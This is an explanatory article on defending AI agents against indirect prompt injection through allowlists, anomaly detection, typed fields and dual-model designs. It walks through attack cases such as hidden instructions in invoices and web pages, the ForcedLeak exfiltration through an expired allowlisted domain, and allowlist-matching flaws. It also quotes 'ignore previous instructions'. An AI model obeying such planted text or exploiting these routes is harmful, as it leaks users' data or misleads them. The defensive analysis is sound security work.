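# Allowlisting and Anomaly Detection for Content Entering an AI Agent's Context

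## How outside text reaches an AI agent and how it can be screened

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a file system. Before each step, the model reads its context, which holds the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. Third parties write much of what the tools return, such as suppliers' emails, company web pages and customer reviews. If one of those texts contains an instruction, the agent may follow it, even though its author has no authority to direct the agent.

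Security researchers call the planting of such instructions indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant and only has to put text where the assistant will later retrieve it. By autumn 2026, criminals were using the technique in ordinary fraud. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. The same month, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, described an invoice fraud campaign with injections aimed at email agents. According to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, the fraudsters sent invoices for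 about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, with an instruction in the message that was invisible to human readers.

One defence is to screen outside text before the model reads it. The screen can use allowlisting, which admits only what someone has approved in advance, or anomaly detection, which admits everything except what looks abnormal.

### From the tool into the context

Suppose a company runs an assistant that takes in 10,000 outside items a day: supplier emails, web pages, and results from tools such as an order database. A clerk asks it which invoices are due this week. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide an agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent first receives the operator's instructions and the clerk's question. It may then fetch background documents and reason about a plan. Next, it generates a tool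 call to search the inbox, and the mail system runs the search. The program around the model then adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. A supplier's email is only a record on a mail server until that last step, when it becomes part of the text the model uses to work out its next action.

The text an agent receives from a web page can differ from what a person sees. A browsing tool commonly passes the page through an extractor, a program that keeps the words and discards the layout. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council page about bin collections, planted six instructions in it and asked an assistant about the bins. The extractor dropped two of the instructions, which were in a code comment and an image description. It passed on the other four as ordinary page text. One was a visible note to AI assistants, and the other three were lines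 hidden only by the page's styling. A person looking at the page saw a subscription price of £52, but the model received both that price and, a few lines further down, a request to tell the user that the subscription was free.

A language model has no built-in way to keep an email or web page separate from the user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with an older attack. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. A hidden line in a job applicant's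 CV can therefore steer a recruiter's system just as the recruiter's own instructions do. David C thinks nobody may ever close this gap completely.

Developers label the parts of the context with role tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these tags affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise each tag. They then applied the probe to text whose style did not match its tag. In three of the models, the probe gave text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag a 79 to 88% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role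 confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Models can follow a tool result over the user even when the instructions are harmless. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on sets of instructions that no single reply could satisfy. In one trial, the operator, the repository settings, the user, a configuration tool and a saved note each demanded a different style for the field names in a data record, and Qwen3-8B followed the tool. When instructions from users, tools and saved notes conflicted, Qwen 3 models followed the later one in 69 to 89% of the replies that followed either. This puts the user at a disadvantage, because a tool result normally comes after the request that prompted it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator's message more often. At most 3% of replies to two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged, so a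 user would seldom learn that the model had followed a tool result instead.

Developers have made crude injections much less effective. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* says the company trains its Claude models to treat instructions inside tool results with scepticism. In one of the tests by Ye and colleagues, plain injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Requests that fit the task are harder to resist. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz with a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the extracted text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

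### The admission decision

Admission is the decision whether a piece of outside content enters the context, and in what form. The program around the model makes this decision after the tool returns its output and before the model reads any of it. The program can do one of four things with a supplier's email: admit it unchanged; refuse it, so that the agent receives an error message or nothing; hold it until a person has looked at it; or admit it with a warning attached or in a reduced form, such as a summary.

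Working systems use all four. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a set-up in which a detector checks every tool output. When the detector flags one, the system either drops the output or stops the task and asks a human. Anthropic recommends running a small model over each output and, if that model flags a possible injection, returning an error or a stripped summary and considering whether to tell the user. It also advises developers to state where each item came from and to wrap outside text in JSON, a data format that marks unambiguously where a piece of text begins and ends.

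The outcomes differ in how much they rely on the model. A warning leaves the hostile instructions in the context and relies on the model to heed the warning instead. A summary removes the instructions only if the program writing it has not followed them, so some designs have a separate model without tools read the email and pass on only fixed fields, such as an amount and a date. Refusing or holding the email keeps the instructions out for certain, but the invoice then goes unread or waits for a clerk.

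### Admission and the control of actions

Much of what vendors call an "agent allowlist" restricts the commands an agent may run or the addresses to which it may send data, not the content that may enter its context. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, shows the difference with an attack in which an unknown sender emails an agent instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them. If the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, the instructions never enter its context. If the agent may instead write only to approved recipients, the instructions enter and the model may well follow them, but the forwarding fails.

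Screening incoming content and limiting the agent's actions each stop attacks that the other misses. A list of approved recipients would not stop the false price on Saxton's council page, because the agent sends nothing to anyone else and only gives its own user a wrong answer. When a screen lets an attack through, only limits on the agent's actions can contain the damage. David C therefore puts more weight on fixed limits to what the system can do than on keeping malicious content away from the model. A list of permitted websites serves both purposes. It determines which pages come in, and it also restricts where the agent can send stolen data, since a request for a web page can carry that data in the address.

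### Default-deny and default-permit

Every screening system needs a rule for items that nobody has explicitly approved or blocked. A default-deny system refuses them, and a default-permit system lets them in. Computer security has long favoured default-deny. E. Glaser suggested in 1965 that a system should grant access only where someone has explicitly permitted it, and by 1975 this was one of the field's design principles, known as fail-safe defaults.

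The main argument for allowlisting is that its mistakes are easier to notice. When an allowlist omits someone who should have access, that person complains and an administrator corrects the list. An intruder missing from a blocklist gets in, and normal use gives no sign of it. The company with the assistant would see the same pattern. A supplier missing from the approved list would call to ask about a late payment, whereas an injection missing from a blocklist would get through without alerting anyone.

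The argument is somewhat weaker for text an agent reads than for stored files. The owner of a file can usually name the people who need it, but much of an assistant's value comes from text by authors nobody could have listed beforehand, such as an email from a new supplier or a web page that answers a new question. Refusal is also a safe way to fail only if a person can see that it happened, because someone has to notice a mistake before they can complain about it. If the assistant silently skips a refused email and reports that no invoices are due, the clerk has no reason to doubt it.

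### Four kinds of screen

An allowlist is the default-deny screen. The company might admit email from the addresses in its supplier register and refuse the rest. The decision doesn't depend on a message's wording, so an injection sent from a listed supplier's hijacked account gets through.

Signatures, attack-trained classifiers and anomaly detectors all work by default-permit, but they differ in what they compare a new item with.

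A signature is a stored pattern of a known attack. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe one for a set of invisible characters known for hiding instructions from human readers but not from AI models. Matches on Microsoft's signature rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). The increase came from fraudsters who had begun using the characters to split up words that email filters look for. Their messages were ordinary phishing and did not target AI agents. A match shows that the pattern is present, but not why it was used. Signatures also fail when an attacker changes the pattern, and David C warns against filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions"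 because attackers can reword such phrases in endless ways.

An attack-trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, then uses what it learned to score new text. It can therefore recognise a reworded attack that matches no stored phrase. PIGuard, a detector released in 2025, is a classifier of this type. Liu found that its training data include 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a public test collection of emails, tables and code with instructions planted in them.

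An anomaly detector learns only what is normal. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a paper about intruders in computer networks, defines the strategy as treating everything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. For the company's inbox, the detector would be trained on months of past supplier emails and would flag messages that differ from them, such as an invoice with a long paragraph addressed to software. It needs no examples of attacks, so it may catch one that nobody has seen before. The paper also notes the strategy's characteristic weakness, which is that an attacker may gradually train the detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

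Screening methods can give different results for the same harmless email. Suppose a new supplier sends its first invoice, in Portuguese, to a company whose suppliers have always written in English. The allowlist blocks the email because the address is new. The signature check finds no match and lets the email through. The attack-trained classifier should also let it through if its training data included enough harmless text of that sort. The anomaly detector may well flag it because both the sender and the language are new.

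Most products sold as prompt-injection detectors are classifiers trained on attacks. Liu assembled a test group of fifteen detectors, all trained classifiers, from the most downloaded text classifiers labelled as prompt-injection detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and newer ones built for agents. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes classifiers that developers train on known injections. Anthropic suggests prompting a general model to judge whether a text tries to redirect the assistant. This screen needs no special training, but it also looks for attacks rather than departures from the normal.

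Evidence about these products therefore applies only partly to anomaly detection. Classifiers and anomaly detectors sit at the same point in the agent's loop, and a false alarm from either affects the user in the same way. However, the error rates of one cannot be assumed to apply to the other. A classifier may miss a new attack because its training data contained nothing like it, whereas an anomaly detector misses attacks that resemble normal traffic. For the same reason, the two will wrongly flag different harmless items.

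### Counting the errors

Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 daily items are attacks, and a detector sorts the day's items as follows. All the counts are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless items | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All items | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 100 of 9,990, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, 8 of 108, or about 7%. The base rate is the share of all items that are attacks, 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%.

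A developer can measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate in a laboratory, using known attacks and harmless text. Precision also depends on the base rate, and Axelsson showed that when attacks are rare, even a very low false-positive rate leaves most alarms false. The base rate is the hardest of these measures to learn in practice, because a company can count the attacks it catches, but those it misses look like any other item until something goes wrong.

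An allowlist raises no alarms to count, but it also excludes harmless items. It can be compared with a detector by counting wrong refusals, which are harmless and useful items that a screen excludes. Counting only useful items affects the comparison. If 60 of the detector's 100 false alarms are unwanted newsletters, the detector has made 40 wrong refusals. If an allowlist turns away 500 harmless emails and 470 of them are advertising, it has made 30.

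## Allowlists of sources

A source allowlist admits content based on where it comes from. The company in the earlier example might list its suppliers' websites and email addresses, along with a handful of tools. Rephrasing an injection would not help an attacker, who would have to deliver it through a source already on the list.

### How the program decides

Suppose the company has listed example.com, the website of its paper supplier, and a clerk asks the assistant when the next delivery is due. The assistant requests a page on docs.example.com. The program first puts the address into a standard form, because the same address can be written in several valid ways. Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets agents read web pages, describes the rules, which include ignoring capitalization and removing the optional dot at the end of a domain name.

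Next, the program compares the host, the part of the address that names the site, with the entries on the list. In Docker's tool, an entry for example.com covers every subdomain, such as docs.example.com, but not badexample.com, which only ends in the same letters. If no entry matches, the program rejects the request before contacting the site.

A listed page may redirect the program to a different address. If the program checked only the original address, anyone able to create a redirect on a listed site could send the agent to any address. Docker's tool therefore checks every new address against the same list.

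Email needs a further check. When the assistant fetches a web page, the program chooses which site to contact, but anyone can send an email and put any name on it. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an authenticated sender, whose identity the mail system has verified, from a name that only appears in the message. A phishing email can display the name of the user's bank and repeat it in the text without coming from the bank. An allowlist of senders is therefore useful only if the program checks the authenticated address against it. Similarly, for a tool, the program has to confirm that it is connecting to the server the administrator approved and not to another with the same name.

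A page's text enters the context only if the page is on the allowlist. If it is not, Anthropic's web fetch tool returns an error code, so the model can report to the clerk that something is missing.

### Source lists in current products

Developers who use Anthropic's web tools can set a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in the same request. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for docs.example.com does not cover the rest of example.com. The search tool also accepts entries for part of a site, such as example.com/blog. The fetch tool compares only the domain, so an entry with a path never matches anything, and a developer who allows only example.com/blog cannot fetch any page on the site, including the blog.

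Vendors often present these lists as a way to stop data leaks. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* recommends allowed domains in a warning about data theft. It also describes a rule that the agent may fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, which stops it from composing a new address with private data inside. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, considers the domain list a much stronger protection than this rule, as long as the listed domains are safe.

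Advice on how strictly to use allowlists varies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), in *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, recommends restricting agents to approved domains or data sources "where feasible" and running a detector over everything they retrieve. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues for strict domain lists on all production agents. In its example, an agent that copies customer data into Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, should be able to reach only the customer database and Salesforce. This would keep the agent away from attackers' sites whatever instructions it encountered.

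Allowlists can also cover tools. Many agents connect to tools through MCP servers, which are programs that follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. By default, anyone who runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can connect it to any MCP server. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains how an administrator can restrict these servers by web address, by the exact command that starts them, or by name. Anthropic warns that restricting by name offers no security, because users choose the names and could call any server "github". It reviews servers before listing them in its public directory, but does not audit the security of any server.

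According to the same guide, if a new policy blocks a server that someone already uses, the server disappears from the menu without warning. Anthropic advises administrators to tell users in advance.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages, which are copies OpenAI already holds, so no live request leaves the company's network. If a prompt injection makes the model try to send a customer list to an attacker's website by including it in a web address, the request never reaches the attacker. The mode also turns off several features, including deep research and the agent mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

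Lockdown Mode is not a source allowlist, because a page can be in the cache without anyone having approved its author. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that injections can still appear in cached pages and uploaded files, and can still make an answer wrong. A cached copy of the fake council page about bin collections would contain the same false subscription price as the live one.

An allowlist of sources defends against injection only if all four of these conditions hold. The source must match the list entry exactly. The listed party must control what appears under its name, and it must remain the same party over time. What it writes must also be harmless.

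### Inexact matches

Programmers have made mistakes in how they compare addresses with an allowlist. Before version 1.0.111, Claude Code checked only whether an address began with a trusted domain, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. An attacker who owned example.com could therefore have set up a site at modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, which begins with a trusted domain, and Claude Code could have contacted it without asking the user.

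Browser Use, a tool for building agents that operate a web browser, had a similar flaw before version 0.1.45. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), the program misread web addresses that included a user name before the site's name when it checked them against its list of allowed domains.

Some inexact matches are less dangerous on an allowlist than on a blocklist. Docker's tool does not recognise every way of writing a numeric internet address, such as 2852039166 for 169.254.169.254. An attacker could use the unusual form to get past a blocklist, but an allowlist would refuse it because it matches no entry. Exact matching is also the easiest of the four premises to satisfy, because a software update can correct a faulty comparison for everyone. Updating the matching code does not help when an entry matches correctly but admits the wrong text.

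### Other people's text on listed sites

The owner of a website often writes only part of it. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a shopping site whose pages combine the developer's own menus with sellers' listings, customers' reviews and advertisements. A user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and an attacker has left a review instructing the agent to reply with the user's credit card details. An allowlist of domains would admit the page because the shop is genuine. Villa and Tan sampled more than 1,500 of the most visited websites and found over 90,000 pieces of content that came from someone other than the site's developer or that an attacker might otherwise control.

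Sites built for sharing are even harder to allowlist. One sample list in Docker's documentation allows github.com and the subdomains of githubusercontent.com, where anyone with a free account can publish files. An entry for an online document service has the same weakness, since it covers both the company's own files and any document a stranger shares with an employee.

Outsiders can also write into a company's internal records. In 2025, the security firm Noma demonstrated this with an attack it named ForcedLeak, which targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Many companies have a web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry as a record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* explains that attackers could type instructions into the form, which the agent would process later when an employee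 asked about the new enquiries.

ForcedLeak is a counterexample to the advice in *Building Browser Agents*. An agent restricted to the customer database and Salesforce would still have read the attacker's text, because the form had put it in the database. A company would almost certainly include its own customer database on its allowlist, even though strangers write parts of it every day. Ma and colleagues therefore reject trusting a whole tool result. In their system, a program separates fields that the platform maintains, such as a record of completed payments, from fields that outsiders can write to.

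### Sources that change hands

ForcedLeak also depended on an outdated allowlist. To get the customer data out, the researchers needed a domain to which Salesforce allowed outgoing requests. They found my-salesforce-cms.com, which was still on Salesforce's list although its registration had expired. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, it was for sale for $5. The injected instructions made the agent put customer data into the address of an image on that domain, and the data reached the researchers' server when the system tried to load the image. According to Information Security Buzz, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July and Salesforce had patched it by 8 September. Salesforce also recovered the domain.

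That list governed where data could go, not what the agent could read. But a lapsed domain on a list of allowed sources would be just as useful to an attacker, who could buy it and publish injections that the agent would accept as coming from the former owner.

Large websites have made the same mistake. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track the script allowlists of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time. They found that attackers could bypass even seemingly secure lists through expired or mistyped domains. A mistyped entry is wrong from the start because it approves whoever registers the misspelled domain.

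Attackers can also take over a source without its ownership changing, as when thieves break into a supplier's mailbox. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot forge an authenticated identity, but a thief who has the password doesn't need to forge one. Approving an MCP server by its address has a similar weakness, because its operator, or someone who has broken into it, can later change what it returns without changing the address.

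### Harmful text from the listed party

Text that a listed party really wrote may still contain an instruction the agent should not follow. Khodayari and Acharya (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners, contributors and outside attackers can all embed instructions in web pages. A supplier might add a note to its invoices asking AI assistants to pay it before anyone else. The invoice is genuine, but the company receiving it never agreed to let suppliers set the order of payment.

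Honest sources can pass on harmful text. A supplier may forward a customer's complaint without noticing a hidden instruction in it, and a security newsletter may quote a prompt injection to warn its readers.

Ma and colleagues separate two properties that a source list tends to treat as one. Text has integrity if nobody can have forged its origin, and it has authorisation if the user wanted to rely on that origin. They give the example of a cryptographically signed advertisement, which has perfect integrity although the user never asked for it. Authorisation can also be narrower than a list entry. A clerk who wants a supplier's delivery dates has a reason to admit its emails, but has not asked the supplier to direct the assistant.

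Source lists therefore work best for a small number of sites that a single organisation writes and maintains, such as a software manual. They give much weaker protection for marketplaces, shared documents and inboxes, where an assistant is also likely to find the text it needs.

### The record of website allowlists

Websites have used allowlists for script sources since long before AI agents existed. In a cross-site scripting attack, an attacker plants a script in someone else's web page, and visitors' browsers run it. A site can limit the damage with a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains that may supply scripts. The attacker can still insert a reference to a script on an unlisted domain, but the browser should refuse to load it.

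In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google tested how well these policies worked. They extracted every policy from a search index of about 106 billion pages, merged duplicates, and automatically checked the remaining 26,011 policies for known weaknesses. Some policies allowed inline scripts (scripts written directly into the page), which removes the protection regardless of the list. Others listed a domain that an attacker could use to supply a script.

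The researchers looked for two common features that make a domain unsafe to list. One is a JSONP interface, which returns data wrapped in a command whose name the requester chooses. An attacker can use it to make the listed domain return a harmful command as a script. The other is a copy of AngularJS, a programming library that can run commands hidden in a page's text. The researchers found JSONP interfaces on 194,908 domains and copies of AngularJS on 101,330.

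| Policies examined by Weichselbaum and colleagues | All distinct policies (26,011) | Strict policies (2,437) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allowed inline scripts without a safeguard | 84.38% | 0% |
| Listed at least one unsafe domain | 75.81% | 41.65% |
| Failed at least one check and could be bypassed | 94.72% | 51.05% |

The total of 94.72% overstates the failure of allowlists, because most of the policies also allowed inline scripts. The strict policies are a fairer test, since they had no such obvious weaknesses and were presumably written with more care. About four in ten of them still listed an unsafe domain. This is a lower bound, because the automated search could not find every kind of bypass.

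Longer lists were less safe. Very short lists were still fairly safe, but the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies with 12 hosts, the median length. Of the 15 domains that websites most often allowlisted for scripts, 14 had unsafe features.

The owners of those domains had not necessarily done anything wrong. A JSONP interface poses no direct risk to its own site and becomes a problem only when another site puts the domain on its allowlist. Similarly, a shop can display customer reviews to people for years before an agent reads them and may treat them as instructions.

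The percentages do not apply to agents. A browser runs any script it has permission to load, while injections often fail against a model. However, an attacker can target an agent through a review box, without needing a JSONP interface or a particular library.

### The record of application allowlists

Organisations also use allowlists to decide which programs may run on their computers. In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, US government guidance written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) judged that this practice could stop unknown malicious software much more effectively than conventional antivirus programs, which look for known threats. The guide does not measure how often such lists fail, but it describes in detail how the kind of entry used affects security.

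An allowlist entry can approve everything in a folder, which is convenient but approves any malicious file that someone puts there. It can approve a file name, which an attacker can copy. It can approve a publisher, identified by a digital signature. The list then needs updating only when the organisation adds a publisher or a publisher changes its key. The strictest entry is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the hash, so the entry approves only one exact version.

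Attackers can also abuse programs that are legitimately on the list. An entry for a publisher admits all of its software, including old versions with known security holes. Some allowlisting products can control scripts only by allowing or blocking the program that runs them, so approving that program approves every script it runs. Sedgewick and colleagues also note that most products check files in storage but do not protect a program's memory while it runs. An attacker may therefore take over an approved program without altering its file.

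A domain entry for an agent is much like a publisher entry. It needs little maintenance because it covers everything the source produces, and it is risky for the same reason. The agent resembles the program that runs scripts because it may act on whatever text it receives.

The guide recommends first running a new allowlist in monitoring mode, which records what would have been blocked but lets everything through. It also says that organisations need dedicated staff to maintain the list. Application allowlisting suits a public kiosk that runs only a web browser, but is generally impractical for small offices and homes without central management. Similarly, a source allowlist is much better suited to an agent with a few fixed tasks than to a general assistant that reads the open web.

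### Narrower entries

The most direct response to these failures is to approve less at a time, for example by listing only part of a website. Browsers let developers restrict scripts to one folder of a domain, but Weichselbaum and colleagues showed that a redirect on another listed domain could defeat the restriction. Docker's and Anthropic's fetching tools for agents match only domains, so a developer cannot use them to approve one organisation's files on GitHub while refusing everyone else's.

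Prismata narrows the allowlist entry to parts of a page. It works down through the page's structure and labels each part as content from the developer, users, sellers or outside sources such as advertisers. A heading such as "Reviews" identifies everything beneath it as users' content before the labelling model has read any of the reviews. Prismata then removes whatever the task does not require. If the task requires reviews, the agent may read them but not click on anything inside them.

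Villa and Tan tested Prismata on simulated websites with three types of attack. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Prismata also disables buttons that are irrelevant to the task, so removing text accounts for only part of the improvement. When a user asks the agent to compare reviews, Prismata does not try to stop fake reviews from persuading the agent to buy the wrong product.

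ROPE admits the text and uses its source later, when the agent is about to take a consequential action. Before a payment, for instance, a program checks that the account number came from the user, from a source the user named or from a protected record. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Ma and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks in one test collection from 49.6% to 0.3%. The agent's completion rate without attacks fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. ROPE controls actions, so it would not correct a false statement in the agent's reply, but it shows that information about sources remains useful after the text is admitted.

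### Hashes, nonces and expiry dates

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that websites approve individual scripts rather than domains. A site can list the hash of a script, or it can attach a nonce, an unguessable code used only once, to each script it wants to run. The browser checks that the nonce on the script matches the one in the policy. An attacker who inserts a script doesn't know the nonce, so the browser refuses to run the script even if it comes from a popular domain.

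Hashes would suit text that an agent reads often and that rarely changes, such as an approved manual. Someone reviews the manual once, and the program rejects any altered copy until a person has reviewed the change. The method does not work for new documents, such as incoming invoices, because nobody can compute their hashes in advance.

A company could imitate a nonce by putting a one-time code in each request to a supplier and admitting only replies that contain it. This would keep out unsolicited messages from strangers, but an attacker who had broken into the supplier's mailbox could read the code and use it. The supplier's own text could also still be harmful.

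To guard against sources that change hands, each entry could expire after a fixed period unless someone confirmed that the domain or address still belonged to the intended party. With a yearly check, a domain that changed hands the day after its review would stay on the list for almost a year. It would be safer to make the entry expire before the domain's registration does. If nobody remembered to renew the entry, the list would then block a legitimate supplier, who might complain, rather than admit whoever registered the domain next. Expiry dates do little about a hijacked mailbox, which a thief may use for only a few days, so the company also needs a quick way to suspend a supplier when something looks wrong.

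## Allowlists of data types and fields

An allowlist can also restrict the types of data an agent receives. The program might accept a yes or no, a number within a range, a date, or one option from a fixed list, and refuse everything else, including all free text. A supplier's email then reaches the agent as a few values instead of prose. The sender does not need to be on an allowlist of sources, because the check does not rely on trusting the sender's words.

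### A reader without tools

Ordinary code struggles to extract values from the email because every supplier lays out invoices differently. The usual solution is to use a second language model, called the quarantined model because it reads the raw text but has no tools. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets this model return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer has written and checked. The model can return several values, but only in short lists.

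For invoices, the company's developer might define three fields: a payee, an amount and a due date. When an email arrives, the program has the quarantined model fill in the fields from the email's text. Ordinary code then checks the values. The payee must be one of the company's 199 registered suppliers or "none of these", the amount must be between $0.01 and $10,000, and the date must be within the next 90 days. If all three values pass, the program adds them to the agent's context, but it never adds the email itself.

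If the email contains an invoice for $4,200 and a hidden instruction for AI assistants to forward the customer list, the quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it has no means of forwarding anything. If it copies the instruction into the payee field, the check fails because no supplier has that name, and the agent receives an error instead of the three permitted values.

The screen also removes harmless text. If the supplier writes "please deduct last month's credit", no field can hold the request, so the agent will pay the full amount with no sign that anything is missing. Wrongly rejecting one sentence is harder to notice than rejecting a whole email, because the rest of the invoice goes through normally.

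### How much a field can carry

An attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can still only choose among the values a field permits. One bit distinguishes two options and *n* bits distinguish 2ⁿ, so a field with *k* options can carry at most log₂(*k*) bits of information per item. When an item has several fields, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add up.

| Field | Permitted values | Options | Maximum bits |
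|---|---|---:|---:|
| Payee | 199 suppliers or "none of these" | 200 | 7.6 |
| Amount | $0.01 to $10,000.00, in cents | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Due date | Any of the next 90 days | 90 | 6.5 |
| Whole invoice | | 18 billion | 34 |

Those 34 bits would be enough for about five characters of ordinary typed text. If the developer added a 200-character field for notes, it could carry about 1,300 bits, and a field of unlimited length would have no maximum. Either field would also let in sentences, so an attacker could again write instructions that the agent might follow.

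A number needs a range, because an integer with unlimited digits could encode a whole paragraph. A long list of small integers could do the same, with one integer for each letter, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. They argue that an integer cannot express a command, which is reasonable as long as the agent does not try to decode it, but setting a range removes the need to rely on that argument.

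An attacker can still do a lot of damage with a few bits. A field recording whether a manager has approved a payment carries only one bit, but a false "yes" could release the money. The log₂(*k*) bound limits how much an attacker can express but not the resulting harm, so the developer still has to consider what the agent would do with each permitted value.

### Keeping text away from the planner

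Some tasks need free text. An assistant that sends a colleague a summary of a report cannot reduce the summary to a few options. For such cases, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads that text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two models cooperate. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software can store the address under a label such as $VAR$. The privileged model can then ask to send a message to $VAR$ without seeing the address, and the software replaces the label with the address when it makes the call.

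Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several related designs:

- In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file contains an invoice. Another model acts on the combined answers without seeing the files.
- In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a call, but it can change the body of an email that the agent had already planned to send.
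- In the code-then-execute pattern, the agent writes its plan as a computer program, which can call tools and pass outside text to quarantined models.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. Its privileged model receives the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program. As the program runs, a quarantined model processes outside text, and an interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check those records against a security policy, such as one that forbids emailing private data to anyone not authorized to read it. Outside text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new branch.

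This protection fails if free text later reaches a model that treats it as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrated the problem with three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated the text as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent's privileged model read the request as coming from its user and added an email to the outside address.

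Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps text returned by tools out of the instruction channel. Any system that stores outside text has a similar problem. The calendar assistant that Jacob and colleagues built saves a stranger's description of a meeting without showing it to the privileged model. If another agent later reads the calendar, the description needs screening again because it is still outside text.

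### Security and completed tasks

Researchers commonly test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. CaMeL stops nearly all of the attacks, but agents using it complete far fewer tasks. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that with one agent model CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 28.3% to 0.4%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 87.0% to 40.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which also presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

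Developers of competing defences have an interest in showing that CaMeL lowers task completion, and an adapted version may perform worse than the original. However, a third test, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), also found a low completion rate. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 AgentDojo tasks with its policies switched on, because the restrictions made many tasks impossible.

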